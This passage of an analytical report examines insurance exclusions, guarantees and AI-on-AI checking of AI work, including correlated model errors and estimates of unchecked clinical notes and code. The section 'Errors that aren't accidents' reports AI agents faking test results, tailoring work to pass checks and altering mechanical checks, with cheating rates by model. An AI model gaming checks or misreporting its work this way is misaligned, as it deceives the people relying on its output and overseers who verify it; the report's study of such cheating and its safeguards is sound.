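The exclusions don't reward businesses for checking AI work. Under CG 40 47, a contractor who uses AI for one estimate could lose cover for a later claim to which that estimate contributed, even if an engineer spent a day checking it. Because using AI puts their cover at risk, some businesses may hide that they use it.

### Cover for lawyers, doctors and auditors

A bad brief or a wrong audit opinion usually costs someone money without injuring anyone or damaging property, so general liability cover rarely applies. Professionals rely instead on malpractice or errors-and-omissions insurance. The ISO forms don't change those policies, but some insurers have written exclusions that do.

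Berkley's "absolute" exclusion is the broadest well-known example. It applies to errors-and-omissions policies and to cover for company directors. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage* (2026) shows that the exclusion's definition of AI includes systems that make predictions or recommendations as well as those that generate text. According to Insurance Journal, it also excludes claims over a policyholder's failure to identify content that someone else made with AI. An auditor whose policy has this exclusion could therefore be uninsured for mistakenly accepting a client's AI-made invoice as genuine.

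IA Magazine's *How Generative AI Is Reshaping Professional Liability Risk for Law Firms* reports that the vast majority of law firms' policies don't expressly exclude AI, and that underwriters say they will cover AI-related claims when firms use AI appropriately. It is unclear whether they would cover a lawyer who files six invented cases without checking them, because an insurer might argue that this wasn't a legal service to the client. If courts accepted that argument, a lawyer who failed to check could lose their cover, a much larger penalty than the typical fine.

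An annual survey of 13 lawyers' malpractice insurers found that AI-related claims are emerging and losses are rising (Snape, 2026, *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds*). Most of the insurers plan to raise their rates in 2026. But Insurance Business' *AI claims reach legal malpractice market* describes other pressures, including wire fraud and, at 11 of the 13 insurers, higher defence costs, so a higher premium isn't necessarily a charge for unchecked AI work.

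Lawyers may be the first professionals to face widespread AI exclusions. Insurance Insider US's *Lawyers test case for professional liability AI risks* reports that insurers began to rethink their policy wording after a series of bad filings, including Sullivan & Cromwell's, and that similar exclusions are spreading to architects and medical facilities. For now, many doctors and auditors probably still have policies that don't mention AI. Such a policy can protect a patient or investor, but a doctor who reads every AI note closely pays the same premium as one who signs the notes unread.

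### Policies that do cover AI errors

There is a small market for insurance specifically against AI errors. Since 2018, the reinsurer Munich Re has offered aiSure, which pays if a seller's AI falls short of the performance level the seller promised. Armilla launched its liability policy in April 2025 and raised the limit to $25 million in January 2026. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) advertises up to $50 million in cover for failures of AI agents. HSB, part of Munich Re, started selling AI liability cover to small businesses in March.

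Leung and colleagues list 14 AI insurance products and link only AIUC's to an audit. That audit covers the system, so it doesn't require anyone to inspect each contract or refund an agent later produces. Leung and colleagues mention no requirement for human review of individual outputs. They worked from public descriptions, so the insurance contracts may contain conditions that the marketing omits and may cover less than it suggests.

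Leung and colleagues found several insurance exclusions for "shadow AI", meaning AI that employees use without their employer's permission, and no product that clearly covers it. A manager who doesn't know that a report is AI work is unlikely to have it checked, so some of the least-checked work is also the least insured.

### What an exclusion does to checking

Some expect exclusions to improve AI work, because firms that lose their cover must pay for their own errors. Others expect them to leave victims with claims against firms that can't pay. The same firm could improve its work and still be unable to pay a claim.

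Suppose a small law firm with $50,000 in assets loses a client's $500,000 claim through an AI error. Its insurance premium is the same whether or not it checks AI work. If the policy covers the error, the firm pays a $10,000 deductible, the insurer pays the rest, and the client recovers everything. If the policy excludes AI errors, the firm loses its $50,000, so it has five times as much reason to check. But if an error still gets through, the client recovers only a tenth of the loss. With the same exclusion, a firm with $5 million in assets would have even more reason to check and could still pay the client in full.

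The gain in checking also depends on whether the firm knows about the exclusion. Lucas (2026) writes in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that most brokers' clients haven't checked their cover. Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?* adds that insurers may narrow cover by changing definitions rather than adding an obvious exclusion, so a firm may find out only when it makes a claim. Until then, the firm checks AI work as if it were still covered, so its clients lose the protection of its insurance without getting more checking in return.

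### Insurers as private regulators

Some legal scholars argue that insurers can do part of a regulator's job. *Operational Agency* (2026) predicts that AI insurers will audit systems, tie premiums to safety practices and refuse to cover unsafe designs. There are precedents in car insurance. Trout (2025) notes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that car insurers developed crash tests long before the federal road safety agency did. Trout also cites a study in which drivers who let insurers monitor them in exchange for a possible discount became 30% safer.

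Critics reply that an insurer wants fewer successful claims, which isn't the same as fewer errors. Trout, who works for AIUC, accepts this as the most serious way regulation by insurance can fail. Insurers that cover employers against discrimination claims, for example, have coached them more on avoiding lawsuits than on treating workers fairly. A malpractice insurer could similarly tell doctors to sign a statement that they reviewed each AI note, which might help in court even if they barely checked the notes.

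Cyber insurance is the closest precedent, but accounts differ on how much it improved security. Insurers first ended up paying for hacking losses under policies that didn't mention hacking, then added exclusions and sold separate cover. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers' nervousness with making safeguards such as multi-factor authentication standard. Schwarcz and Wolff think insurers did little to reduce their customers' overall risk. Insurers relied on questionnaires, set most premiums by revenue or industry, and avoided intrusive inspections for fear of losing customers. When ransomware claims jumped in 2019 and 2020, they doubled or tripled many premiums, for careful customers as well as careless ones.

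Both accounts may be right, because multi-factor authentication is unusually easy to inspect. It is either on or off, though Schwarcz and Wolff warn that even here questionnaires can miss how a company set it up. The nearest equivalent for AI work is an automatic citation checker that keeps a record of every brief it checks. A malpractice insurer could require one now, but it would have much more trouble confirming that a lawyer had read the cases or that a doctor had noticed a missing symptom.

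Competition weakens insurers' interest in finding better checks. If one insurer spends $1 million to learn which kind of review catches the most errors, its rivals can copy the answer. Trout's earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), lists this problem along with resistance from customers. American nuclear plants largely avoid the copying problem because they jointly own an insurer, which requires them to join a body that inspects them. That arrangement could suit a few large AI developers. Inspecting thousands of small law firms and clinics would cost far more relative to the premiums they pay, and Trout finds that insurers generally make much less effort with small businesses.

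### Sellers that guarantee the outcome

Catalini and colleagues propose "Liability-as-a-Service", in which AI companies compete by accepting liability for their results. A company selling contract reviews, for example, would promise to pay for any harmful clause it missed, rather than just warn that the review may be wrong. Because it would lose money from its own errors, it would have a reason to check for them.

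Bauer (2026), in *Three Ceilings*, identifies three limits on such promises: whether the client can prove the failure, whether the seller can pay, and how large a payment a court will enforce. If a failure costs the client v and the client can prove it with probability θ, the promised payment has to be at least v/θ to cover the loss on average. The promise works only if

v/θ ≤ the smaller of L and m × v,

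where L is the most the seller can pay and m is the multiple of the actual loss that a court will enforce.

Suppose a failure costs $100,000 and clients can prove four failures in five. To cover the loss on average, the agreed payment has to be $125,000 per proven failure. Bauer puts m, the largest enforceable payment as a multiple of the loss, at about one in the United States, where courts tend to reject agreed payments well above the loss. The client could therefore enforce only about $100,000 and would recover about $80,000 per failure on average. In England m is somewhere between 1.2 and 4, so the limit would be between $120,000 and $400,000.

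For large jobs, the seller's ability to pay matters more. In one of Bauer's examples, a law firm with $20 million in professional cover handles a $10 million matter. If an exclusion removes the cover and the firm's own capital is assumed to be 15% of that $20 million, the firm can promise to pay no more than $3 million. The example requires an exclusion like Berkley's, since the ISO forms don't apply to professional cover.

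However, Bauer's test, which requires a guarantee to compensate the client fully, is stricter than it needs to be to encourage checking. A seller that bears only 80% of the loss already has most of the incentive it needs, as the earlier publisher example showed. The most important limit is therefore whether customers can prove that the work was bad. A seller can safely guarantee long-range investment advice if its customers will never be able to prove it was bad.

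Sellers of legal AI, by contrast, are currently pushing liability onto the firms that use their tools, according to Insurance Insider US. A guarantee like those behind aiSure is more practical where buyer and seller can measure performance, for example by the share of invoices an AI system reads correctly. The guarantee gives the seller a reason to test and improve the system, but the buyer still has to find the invoices it misreads.

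### Where unchecked work costs more to insure

Legal work comes closest to having an insurance price on unchecked work. Malpractice insurers are seeing claims involving AI and may refuse to pay when a lawyer plainly failed to check its output. This could penalize the most careless lawyers, but insurers don't yet regularly give careful firms a discount. Insurers will probably require a citation check next, because it is cheap and leaves a record.

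In software, the audit behind AIUC's insurance policy gives sellers of AI agents a reason to pay for testing, but it does little to make companies check the code that their own programmers approve without reading.

Insurance for doctors and auditors mostly spreads the cost of errors without rewarding those who look for them. A hospital that insures itself is an exception, because it keeps whatever it saves on claims by paying for better review. Companies that use AI for their own financial analysis generally bear the loss from a bad decision, so they have a reason to check the work even without an insurer.

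Publishers can buy media insurance, and Leung and colleagues report that insurers are starting to limit its coverage of AI. That may lead publishers to check for defamation or copied text. But a reader who loses money because of a wrong debt figure in a free article will rarely have a claim against the publisher, so the error doesn't raise the premium.

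## Whether AI can do the checking

AI systems can now do some checking for almost nothing, although the forecasts so far assume that it takes up a person's time. In an experiment Lijo ran in October 2026, 540 AI reviewer sessions came to $9.27 at list prices, less than two cents each.

At that price, even the website's publisher in the earlier example has a reason to check. Catching every error would save the publisher only about one minute per article, which is too little to justify nine minutes of an editor's time but easily worth two cents.

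This leads to a serious objection to any forecast that work will go unchecked:

1. An AI system can check a piece of AI work for a few cents.
2. The check finds most of the errors.
3. Whoever runs the check wants to find errors and corrects the ones it reveals.
4. Every domain can therefore afford effective checking, and the unchecked share will fall towards zero.

Checking has become far cheaper wherever a computer can read the sources. Low prices help most when checking means redoing the work. A lawyer who repeats five hours of research to look for a missing case spends $1,500, and the sanctions in the earlier legal example never justified that expense. If an AI system could repeat the research for $5 and always found the missing case, the check would pay for itself even if courts caught only about 1% of such omissions.

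People still have to deal with false alarms. If the AI wrongly objects to 5% of 950 correct drafts, dismissing those objections at 15 minutes each takes a person about 12 hours. But a nine-minute human check of 1,000 drafts would take 150 hours, so the AI check still requires far less human time. The other two premises are much weaker.

### When the checker makes the same mistake

*Correlated errors* are errors that the producer and the checker tend to make on the same items, so the check misses them. Two AI systems can share errors because they learned from the same texts or rely on the same faulty source. If an AI scribe mishears the name of a drug, a checker that reads the transcript instead of listening to the recording will find nothing wrong.

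Suppose an AI system drafts 1,000 briefs and makes an error in 50 of them. The table compares two checkers. The first misses 10% of the errors, independently of the drafting system. The second shares 60% of the drafting system's mistakes and misses 10% of the rest.

| Checker | Errors caught | Errors that escape | Briefs with an escaped error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50 | 5% |
| Independent | 45 | 5 | 0.5% |
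| Shares 60% of the producer's mistakes | 18 | 32 | 3.2% |

If it raises no false alarms, the checker with shared mistakes still judges 96.8% of the briefs correctly, so the problem is hard to detect from its overall accuracy.

A careful firm gains little from a checker that isn't independent. Under Lijo's break-even rule, a person should spend about nine minutes checking each draft when 5% of drafts contain an error, and no time when fewer than 0.85% do. The firm could skip human checking after the independent check, but after the other check a person should still spend between six and seven minutes on each draft. The publisher never paid for human checking, so its readers benefit from either checker. Even the weaker one would cut the share of faulty articles from 5% to 3.2%.

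Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a general formula. If two models wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of a set of false claims, the share that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. With error rates of 10% and 5%, both models accept 0.5% of the false claims if their errors are independent and about 2.5% if ρ is 0.3. The most they can both accept is 5%.

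### How often models are wrong together

Models share errors far more often than they would by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random choices would have matched a third of the time. In a second comparison, with 349 models, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when different companies had built them.

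The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it isn't the share of errors an AI checker would miss. If a checker also gets wrong half of the questions the producer got wrong, and gives the same wrong answer as the producer on 60% of that half, it misses 30% of the producer's errors.

Adding more checkers helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If k judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, they are worth

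k/(1 + (k − 1) × φ)

independent judges. In this test φ was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent judges, and an unlimited number of similar models would be worth only about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more similar.

Many of the sentences were ambiguous, and Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as correct, so some of the errors may have been reasonable readings. But by the same measure, panels of people were about twice as independent as the models.

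Buying the checker from a different company may not do much to prevent shared errors. The three pairs of models with the most similar errors in Kohli's test all came from different companies. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models, whose internal activity outsiders can inspect. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one cut the share of false claims that both accepted from 9.8% to 8.9% by one method, but raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% by another. Accuracy mattered more than family. Reading a model's verdict from its internal activity was more accurate than relying on its written answer, and it cut shared errors from 13.3% to 9.1%.

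Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. A firm can ask two models whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether 61 is larger than 72. If both models answer yes to both questions, they share an error. The method fails when both models answer no to the first question and yes to the second, because those answers are wrong but consistent.

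Sometimes every available model is wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models 330 mathematics problems, and all of them failed the same 17 (5.2%). The correlations between pairs of models predicted fewer than half as many shared failures. No vote among the models could have fixed those errors, though newer models would probably solve some of the problems. In a test on programming, every model failed the same 7.9% of tasks, but Chen could detect those failures by running the code.

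### Whether better AI makes shared errors worse

Bauer argues that AI becomes less useful as a check on itself as it improves. Better models lose their random errors first, so a growing share of the remaining errors are common to many models, and a checker built on the same model can't see them. In Bauer's formula, the chance of establishing that AI work has failed is

θ₀ × (1 − ξκ),

where θ₀ is the chance with an independent checker, κ is the common share of errors and ξ is the degree to which the checker has the producer's blind spots.

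In the earlier guarantee example, a failure cost the client $100,000 and clients could prove 80% of failures. If ξ is 0.5 and κ rises from 0.4 to 0.8, the share they can prove falls from 64% to 48%. The payment needed to compensate clients on average then rises from about $156,000 to $208,000 per proven failure.

Bauer is preparing a book for practitioners that draws on this work, and runs a compliance advisory firm, which has more to sell if AI can't check AI output.

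Even if better models share a larger proportion of their errors with their checkers, fewer errors may escape as AI improves. Suppose a model makes 50 errors, and its checker misses the 20 they share but catches the rest. If a better model makes 10 errors and its checker misses 8, the proportion missed rises from 40% to 80%, but the number that escape falls from 20 to 8. The evidence that this proportion rises also comes largely from multiple-choice tests like those of Kim and colleagues, rather than from briefs or clinical notes.

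### Looking up an answer

Bauer makes an exception for compiling code, proving theorems formally and reconciling accounts. A fixed procedure decides the result, so it doesn't matter whether the AI doing the check also did the work. Comparing a figure with a filing, or confirming that a court case exists, is nearly as mechanical. The AI has to find the right page, but the answer comes from the page, not the model's memory.

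Lijo tested an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, on this kind of work. The reviewer checked briefs that each had nine figures from the accounts of three companies, and Lijo planted a wrong figure in some of the briefs. It could look up one figure at a time in filings too recent to be in its training data. It caught 32% of the planted errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine.

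The instructions set the time for a lookup at 3 minutes and the time lost to a missed error at 10 hours. Checking all nine figures therefore took 27 minutes, which is worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contain an error. When the reviewer had the true error rate, it nearly always checked all the figures or none, switching from none to all at close to 4.5%.

Lijo then told the reviewer that 3% of briefs contained an error, when the true share was 30%. The reviewer checked about seven fewer of the nine figures than when it had the true rate, and the share of briefs that went to the client with a wrong figure rose from zero to 22.5%. Using the values in the instructions, the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but added 135 minutes of losses.

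Warning the reviewer hardly helped. Lijo ran another 40 reviews with an added instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of them, the reviewer labeled the 3% figure unverified but still checked nothing.

The false error rate caused these failures by making checking seem unprofitable. Shared blind spots weren't the cause, since the reviewer corrected the error every time it looked up a line that exposed it. A firm could avoid the problem by having a program require all nine lookups, which actually cost cents and don't take 27 minutes. The experiment was small and tested one model on planted errors, but a firm could easily make the same mistake by copying a vendor's accuracy claim into its checker's instructions.

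### Judging without an answer to look up

Some checking depends on judgement, such as deciding whether a research proposal is good. A model that picks the better of two proposals 55% of the time would get only about five more right over 100 pairs than a coin toss would, and a firm that tested it on those pairs couldn't tell its score apart from luck. Models could become much better at writing code without becoming better at this kind of judgement, because a computer can test code automatically but can't test a proposal.

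Research proposals are an extreme case of work that is hard for AI to check, because experts often disagree about them. An AI checker can probably do better at deciding whether a court case supports a lawyer's argument, since it can read the whole case. A bank's forecast of loan losses is closer to a research proposal, because no document contains the right answer.

### Errors that aren't accidents

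AI agents sometimes cheat, for example by faking a test result. Gray Swan, an AI security start-up, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 with figures on how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The highest rates were 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Ordinary work may give agents fewer chances to cheat than these scenarios do.

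Cheating is harder to catch than accidental error because the agent may tailor its work to pass the check. Suppose a batch of work contains 40 accidental errors and 10 faked results, and a checker catches 90% of the accidents but only 20% of the fakes. It misses four accidents and eight fakes, so fakes make up two-thirds of the errors it misses, though they were only a fifth of all the errors.

Even a mechanical check fails if the agent can alter it. To prevent this, a firm can run its tests on a computer the agent can't reach and have the checker take figures directly from the filing rather than from a file the agent supplied. If some models cheat much less often than others, using one of them to do the work may also prevent more undetected errors than adding a better checker.

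### How businesses already use AI to check AI

Some businesses already rely on one AI system to check another. *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026) describes this practice among British business leaders surveyed by GWI, an audience research company. Of these leaders, 81% used AI as an everyday tool, and 56% had made a major decision based on an AI insight that later proved wrong or misleading. GWI has a commercial interest in such worries because it sells data for use in AI systems and promotes that data in *The AI trust problem* as a remedy for unreliable AI.

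Databox's *Using AI You Don’t Trust* (2026) surveyed more than 100 business users and found that 37% had put the same question to a different AI in the previous 30 days, and 23% had recalculated the numbers from the source data. Databox also showed people an AI-written summary with three planted errors, next to the data. Those who normally went back to the source caught nearly three times as many errors as those who asked another AI.

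The survey is small, and Databox sells an AI tool that works from customers' own data. People who go back to the source may just be better analysts. The test measured what people noticed, so it can't show how many of the errors a second AI would have found.

Asking another AI the same question is a poor check because two models that make the same mistake will agree. Asking the same model to reread its answers may not help either; Ahuja's self-checking pass left accuracy unchanged. A model given the source and told to compare every figure with it is a much better checker and costs little more.

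### Whether anyone wants to find the errors

Cheap checking doesn't help if the person who orders the check would rather not find errors, and it can make a misleading approval easier to get. Suppose a company has a faulty credit report and runs five AI checkers, each with an independent 80% chance of catching the error. The chance that at least one of them passes the report is 67%, and the company can show its lender only that result. The five checks cost about ten cents in total, whereas the company would have had to pay each of five human auditors a fee.

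The lender can protect itself by choosing the checker and running it on the original records. It can now afford to do this for small loans too. Individual savers are in a weaker position, because a fund company that profits from their mistakes has no reason to use an effective checker, even a free one.

### Which domains gain

Free articles and small software projects could gain the most, because many of them now get no checking. An AI system could compare a local newspaper's summary of a council meeting with the recording and catch that the vote on a plan was postponed, when the summary said the council had rejected the plan. A volunteer software project could get tests and a basic security review without a second programmer. Someone still has to set up these checks, and an article based on a private interview has no public record to compare it with.

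Readers could also run their own checks. A reader who could lose $1,000 from a wrong figure has good reason to spend two cents checking it, but the reader in the earlier example, who gained one cent from a check, does not.

AI checking helps in law and finance wherever there are records to compare. AI can confirm quotations, match payments to invoices and look for missing cases at a price small firms can afford. Large firms already do much of this, so they will mostly save time. In medicine, an AI system could compare each note with a recording of the visit, which would catch some of the omissions that doctors find hard to spot. It couldn't detect that a note left out something the doctor saw but never said aloud.

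Cheap AI checking changes much less where the answer depends on judgement or on future events. A second AI can check whether an investment plan follows an adviser's rules, but not whether the customer will panic and sell when prices fall. It may also approve software that meets a flawed specification.

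## How much AI work is used and how much of it is checked

A two-cent AI checker can lower the unchecked share, but the number of errors that reach people also depends on how much AI work they use. Over a year, the expected number in a domain is

escaped errors = N × U × q,

where N is the number of pieces of AI work that people use, U is the unchecked share and q is the fraction of pieces that contain an error. Multiplying by c, the average total loss from an escaped error, gives the harm. The formula assumes that errors are as common in the unchecked work as in the rest. If people pick out the riskiest pieces to check, fewer errors escape than it predicts.

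A domain that checks most of its AI work can still leave more unchecked than one that checks little, if it uses far more of it. Suppose hospitals use 10 million AI-drafted notes a year and effectively check 95% of them, while small publishers run 200,000 AI articles and check 10%. That leaves 500,000 notes and 180,000 articles unchecked. If 2% of each contain an error, 10,000 errors go uncaught in the hospitals and 3,600 at the publishers. The publishers' errors do more harm in total only if an error in an article does nearly three times as much harm as one in a note.

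When output grows and the number of checkers stays the same, unchecked work grows faster than output. A team that checks 800 of the 1,000 pieces it produces each month leaves 200 unchecked. If AI doubles the team's output to 2,000 and the team still checks 800, it leaves 1,200 unchecked, six times as many.

### How much AI each profession uses

Most surveys of AI use cover one profession, and the wording of their questions varies. *Agents on a leash* (2026), a poll by the programming question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, asked 1,100 people across several industries in late April whether they used AI agents "in your work (development or otherwise)". Daily use was 55% in financial technology, 50% in media and advertising, 44% in software development, 36% in healthcare and 31% in banking.

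Those figures come from a poll of 13 industries, with an average of at most 85 respondents each, so chance alone could move an industry's figure by about ten points. Many respondents were developers, so the healthcare figure probably describes hospital programmers better than doctors.

The site's main survey is much larger, with 30,903 responses from 169 countries. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 73% of people who use AI coding assistants or agents use them daily. But respondents chose to take part, mostly after seeing the survey on Stack Overflow's website, blog or email list, according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026). The question also changed this year, from AI tools in the "development process" to AI tools or agents in the person's "role at work", so comparisons with earlier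 years are unreliable.

The share of code that AI writes matters more for N than the number of programmers who use AI. *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026) takes the 47% from a survey by JetBrains, which makes programming tools. beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey* (2026) reports an average of 56% among web developers, up from 28% in 2025, but warns that people who care about AI are more likely to answer. The highest figure, 65% of committed code, is from the *State of Code Developer Survey 2027* by Sonar, which sells tools for checking code. Roughly half is a reasonable guess for programmers who answer such surveys, but the average for all programmers could be lower.

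Developers mostly use AI where they can judge the result. In the main Stack Overflow survey, 67% used it to write code in areas they knew, and only 20% used it to deploy, run or repair live systems.

Estimates of AI use among lawyers depend heavily on who was surveyed. The lowest recent figure is 62%, up from 30% in 2024, in the State Bar of Texas' *Texas attorneys' AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) reports 83% among more than 700 lawyers. *Scaling up*, by LexisNexis, which sells legal AI, reports 94% among 543 British legal professionals in mid-2026. Nearly all large firms have adopted AI. Bloomberg Law's *Law Firms Adopt AI Tools at Unheard-Of Pace as Enthusiasm Grows* (2026) found that all 40 firms with at least 500 lawyers that gave details of their technology used AI tools made for legal work in 2025.

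How often people use AI is a better guide to the volume of AI work than how many people use it, because some users may use it only once a month. In Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026), 70% of law-firm attorneys used AI at least weekly, and the share using it three or more times a week rose from 27% to 47% in a year. LawNext's *AI adoption among legal professionals has more than doubled in a year* (2026) reports that most firms still had no formal AI policy or training programme in autumn 2025, based on a survey of more than 1,300 legal professionals.

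For doctors, the best source is the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which covered 1,692 American physicians in January and early February. The headline figure of 81% using AI in their work includes 9% who weren't sure which AI tools their practice offered. Asked which of 17 uses they "currently incorporate" into their practice, 72% named at least one. The most common was summarising medical research (39%). Physicians also used AI to draft discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes (30%), for billing codes, charts or visit notes (28%), and for help with a diagnosis (17%).

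In publishing, AI use can be estimated from the text itself, so the results don't depend on who answers a survey. Russell and colleagues ran an AI detector on American newspapers, and it flagged 9.1% of articles in 2025. For research papers, *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* cites an estimate that AI had modified 22.5% of the content of computer science abstracts, up from 2.4% before ChatGPT. Hardly anyone wrote abstracts with AI before ChatGPT, so the 2.4% is probably mostly false alarms, and the real increase is about 20 percentage points.

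The public's use of AI is harder for professionals to see. In the American Medical Association survey, 30% of physicians thought that most of their patients were probably using AI, but only 8% said that most of their patients told them so. These figures are doctors' guesses, but they matter for checking because a doctor can't correct advice that a patient never mentions. Someone who asks a chatbot about a lease or a pension may not see a professional, and the AI companies are in the best position to count those questions.

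### What people say about checking

Of the 1,149 developers surveyed for Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), 96% didn't fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% said they always checked AI-assisted code before committing it.

The 52% of developers who don't always check their code may still check most of it, so the share of code that goes unchecked could be below 52%. If they check half of their changes and all developers write the same amount, 74% of changes get some kind of check. If those checks catch 60% of errors, 44% of all errors get caught. The same survey answer is therefore compatible with an unchecked share of 26% by the developers' own standard and 56% by the stricter standard of errors caught.

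In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 48% of 14,304 respondents said they trusted AI output when they could easily verify it. The match with Sonar's figure is a coincidence, since being able to verify output isn't the same as verifying it. Only 6.6% trusted AI for many tasks including important decisions. Stack Overflow combines these two groups with others who have partial trust to report that 87% have some trust in AI output, up from 31% in 2025. Most of that increase may come from changes to the answer options.

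Lawyers describe much stricter habits. *Why won't attorneys use AI output they can't verify?*, from the legal AI company Supio, reports that 99% of lawyers say they won't use AI content they can't verify, and 79% want a person to review every output. But a lawyer can meet the first standard without opening a cited case, as long as the case is available to check.

In the American Medical Association's published results, 88% of physicians consider it important for a trusted body to validate a tool's safety and effectiveness and keep monitoring it. This would audit the system but leave the doctor to find the errors in each note. The published results don't include how often physicians check AI work.

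Self-reports probably overstate how well people in every profession check AI work. Lawyers and doctors have a duty to review what they sign, so admitting that they don't is awkward even in an anonymous survey. "Check" can also mean anything from a glance to an hour spent reading the sources. And people can't report the errors they missed, so a doctor who reads every note but overlooks half of the mistakes will sincerely report catching them all.

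Some of the bias runs the other way, because Sonar has a commercial reason to publicise a low checking rate. In its newer survey, 76% of developers said they couldn't verify AI code fast enough. Other reports describe similar problems. *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a JetBrains report in which teams complained of pressure on reviews, and *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code* (Cawley, 2026) describes a study which found that verification "has not kept pace".

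Studies have observed how people check only some of this work, and the checking is usually worse than people report. In the experiment with AI-drafted replies to patients, most doctors trusted the drafts, yet they missed the errors in most of the faulty ones. Most of the agents' pull requests on GitHub got no review, although the large organisations that Bodkin and colleagues studied reviewed most changes. These review records can't confirm or refute Sonar's 48%, because Sonar asked programmers about checking their own work.

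People also value sources more often than they open them. In the main Stack Overflow survey, 93% of respondents called source attribution at least somewhat important for trusting an AI answer, but only 16% said they visited the site more often to check where such answers came from. Respondents may also check elsewhere.

### An estimate for clinical notes and code

A rough calculation for 1,000 physicians and 1,000 programmers shows how much the uncertainty in each input matters. It treats U as the share of errors that checking misses.

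For clinical notes, the low estimate of AI use is 28%, the share of physicians who used it for documentation in January. The high estimate is 61%, the share who were using it or expected to within the year, among physicians who considered it relevant to their practice. Each physician would produce about 1,500 AI-drafted notes a year at the pace of the Davis pilot, or 4,000 if they saw 20 patients a day for 200 days. The Davis pilot also gives the range for serious errors, 3% to 8%. Estimates of the share of errors that review misses run from 12%, based on human review of speech-recognition notes, to 67%, based on the experiment with patient messages.

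For code, suppose each programmer merges 50 to 200 changes a year and AI writes 47% to 65% of them. The unchecked share ranges from 20%, the figure for the large organisations, to 61%, the figure for the agents' pull requests that Duma and colleagues examined on GitHub. The share of changes that contain a serious fault can't be found from review records, so the range of 1% to 20% is a guess.

| | Notes, low | Notes, high | Code changes, low | Code changes, high |
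|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI pieces used per year | 420,000 | 2,440,000 | 23,500 | 130,000 |
| Unchecked share | 12% | 67% | 20% | 61% |
| Unchecked pieces | 50,000 | 1,630,000 | 4,700 | 79,000 |
| Pieces with a serious error | 3% | 8% | 1% | 20% |
| Serious errors that escape | 1,500 | 131,000 | 47 | 15,900 |

The ends of these ranges are unlikely, because all the inputs would have to be low or all of them high. The ranges also count every note by anyone who uses AI for notes, which overstates the number of notes involving AI.

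Doubling any input doubles the result, so the most uncertain input adds the most uncertainty to the estimate. For notes, that input is the unchecked share, whose high value is 5.6 times its low value. The ratio is less than three for each of the other inputs. For code, it is the error rate, whose high value is 20 times its low value. A hospital would narrow its estimate most by measuring what its doctors miss, and a software company by searching a random sample of merged changes for faults. Another survey of how often people use AI would barely narrow either estimate.

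Doctors leave more work unchecked in total than programmers do, unless the values for notes are near the low end of their range and those for code are near the high end. This is because doctors write far more notes than programmers write code changes, even though doctors sign nearly every note and many code changes have no reviewer. The estimate of the programmers' unchecked share may be too high, because automated tests catch some faults in changes that nobody reviews.

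But a note concerns one patient, while a code change can reach millions of users. With the low values, the programmers' errors do more total harm if a faulty change does at least 32 times as much harm as a faulty note. With the high values, the threshold is about 8 times. A faulty change to a hospital's prescribing software could easily pass either threshold, but a misplaced button on a website would not.

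### A ranking of domains in four stages

Wenjun Cao, an independent researcher, ranks domains by how far checking has eroded in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*. Cao's main concern is whether evaluators can still tell work that took years of human learning from cheap imitations. Inspection is worthwhile when

g × Δq ≥ c_v,

where g is how reliably inspection separates the two, from zero to one, Δq is the difference in their value and c_v is the cost of inspecting one item. Suppose careful work is worth $200, careless work is worth $50 and an inspection costs $30. With g at 0.5, inspecting gains $75 and is worth the cost. If AI makes careless work look so good that g falls to 0.1, the gain is $15 and evaluators stop.

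Everyone then gets the same price. If half of the work is careful, buyers pay the average, $125. Anyone whose careful work costs them $150 loses money and quits, which lowers the average and drives out others. Cao calls this *value collapse*. Economists know it as adverse selection, as in the market for used cars.

| Stage | Example | Cao's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intact checking | Clinical medicine | Patient safety makes review worth its cost |
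| 2. Checking backed by sanctions | Law | Penalties make skipping the check too expensive |
| 3. Overwhelmed review | Academic publishing | Reviewers could check each item but not all of them |
| 4. Rewards blind to source | Content platforms | Attention earns the same money whoever, or whatever, made the work |

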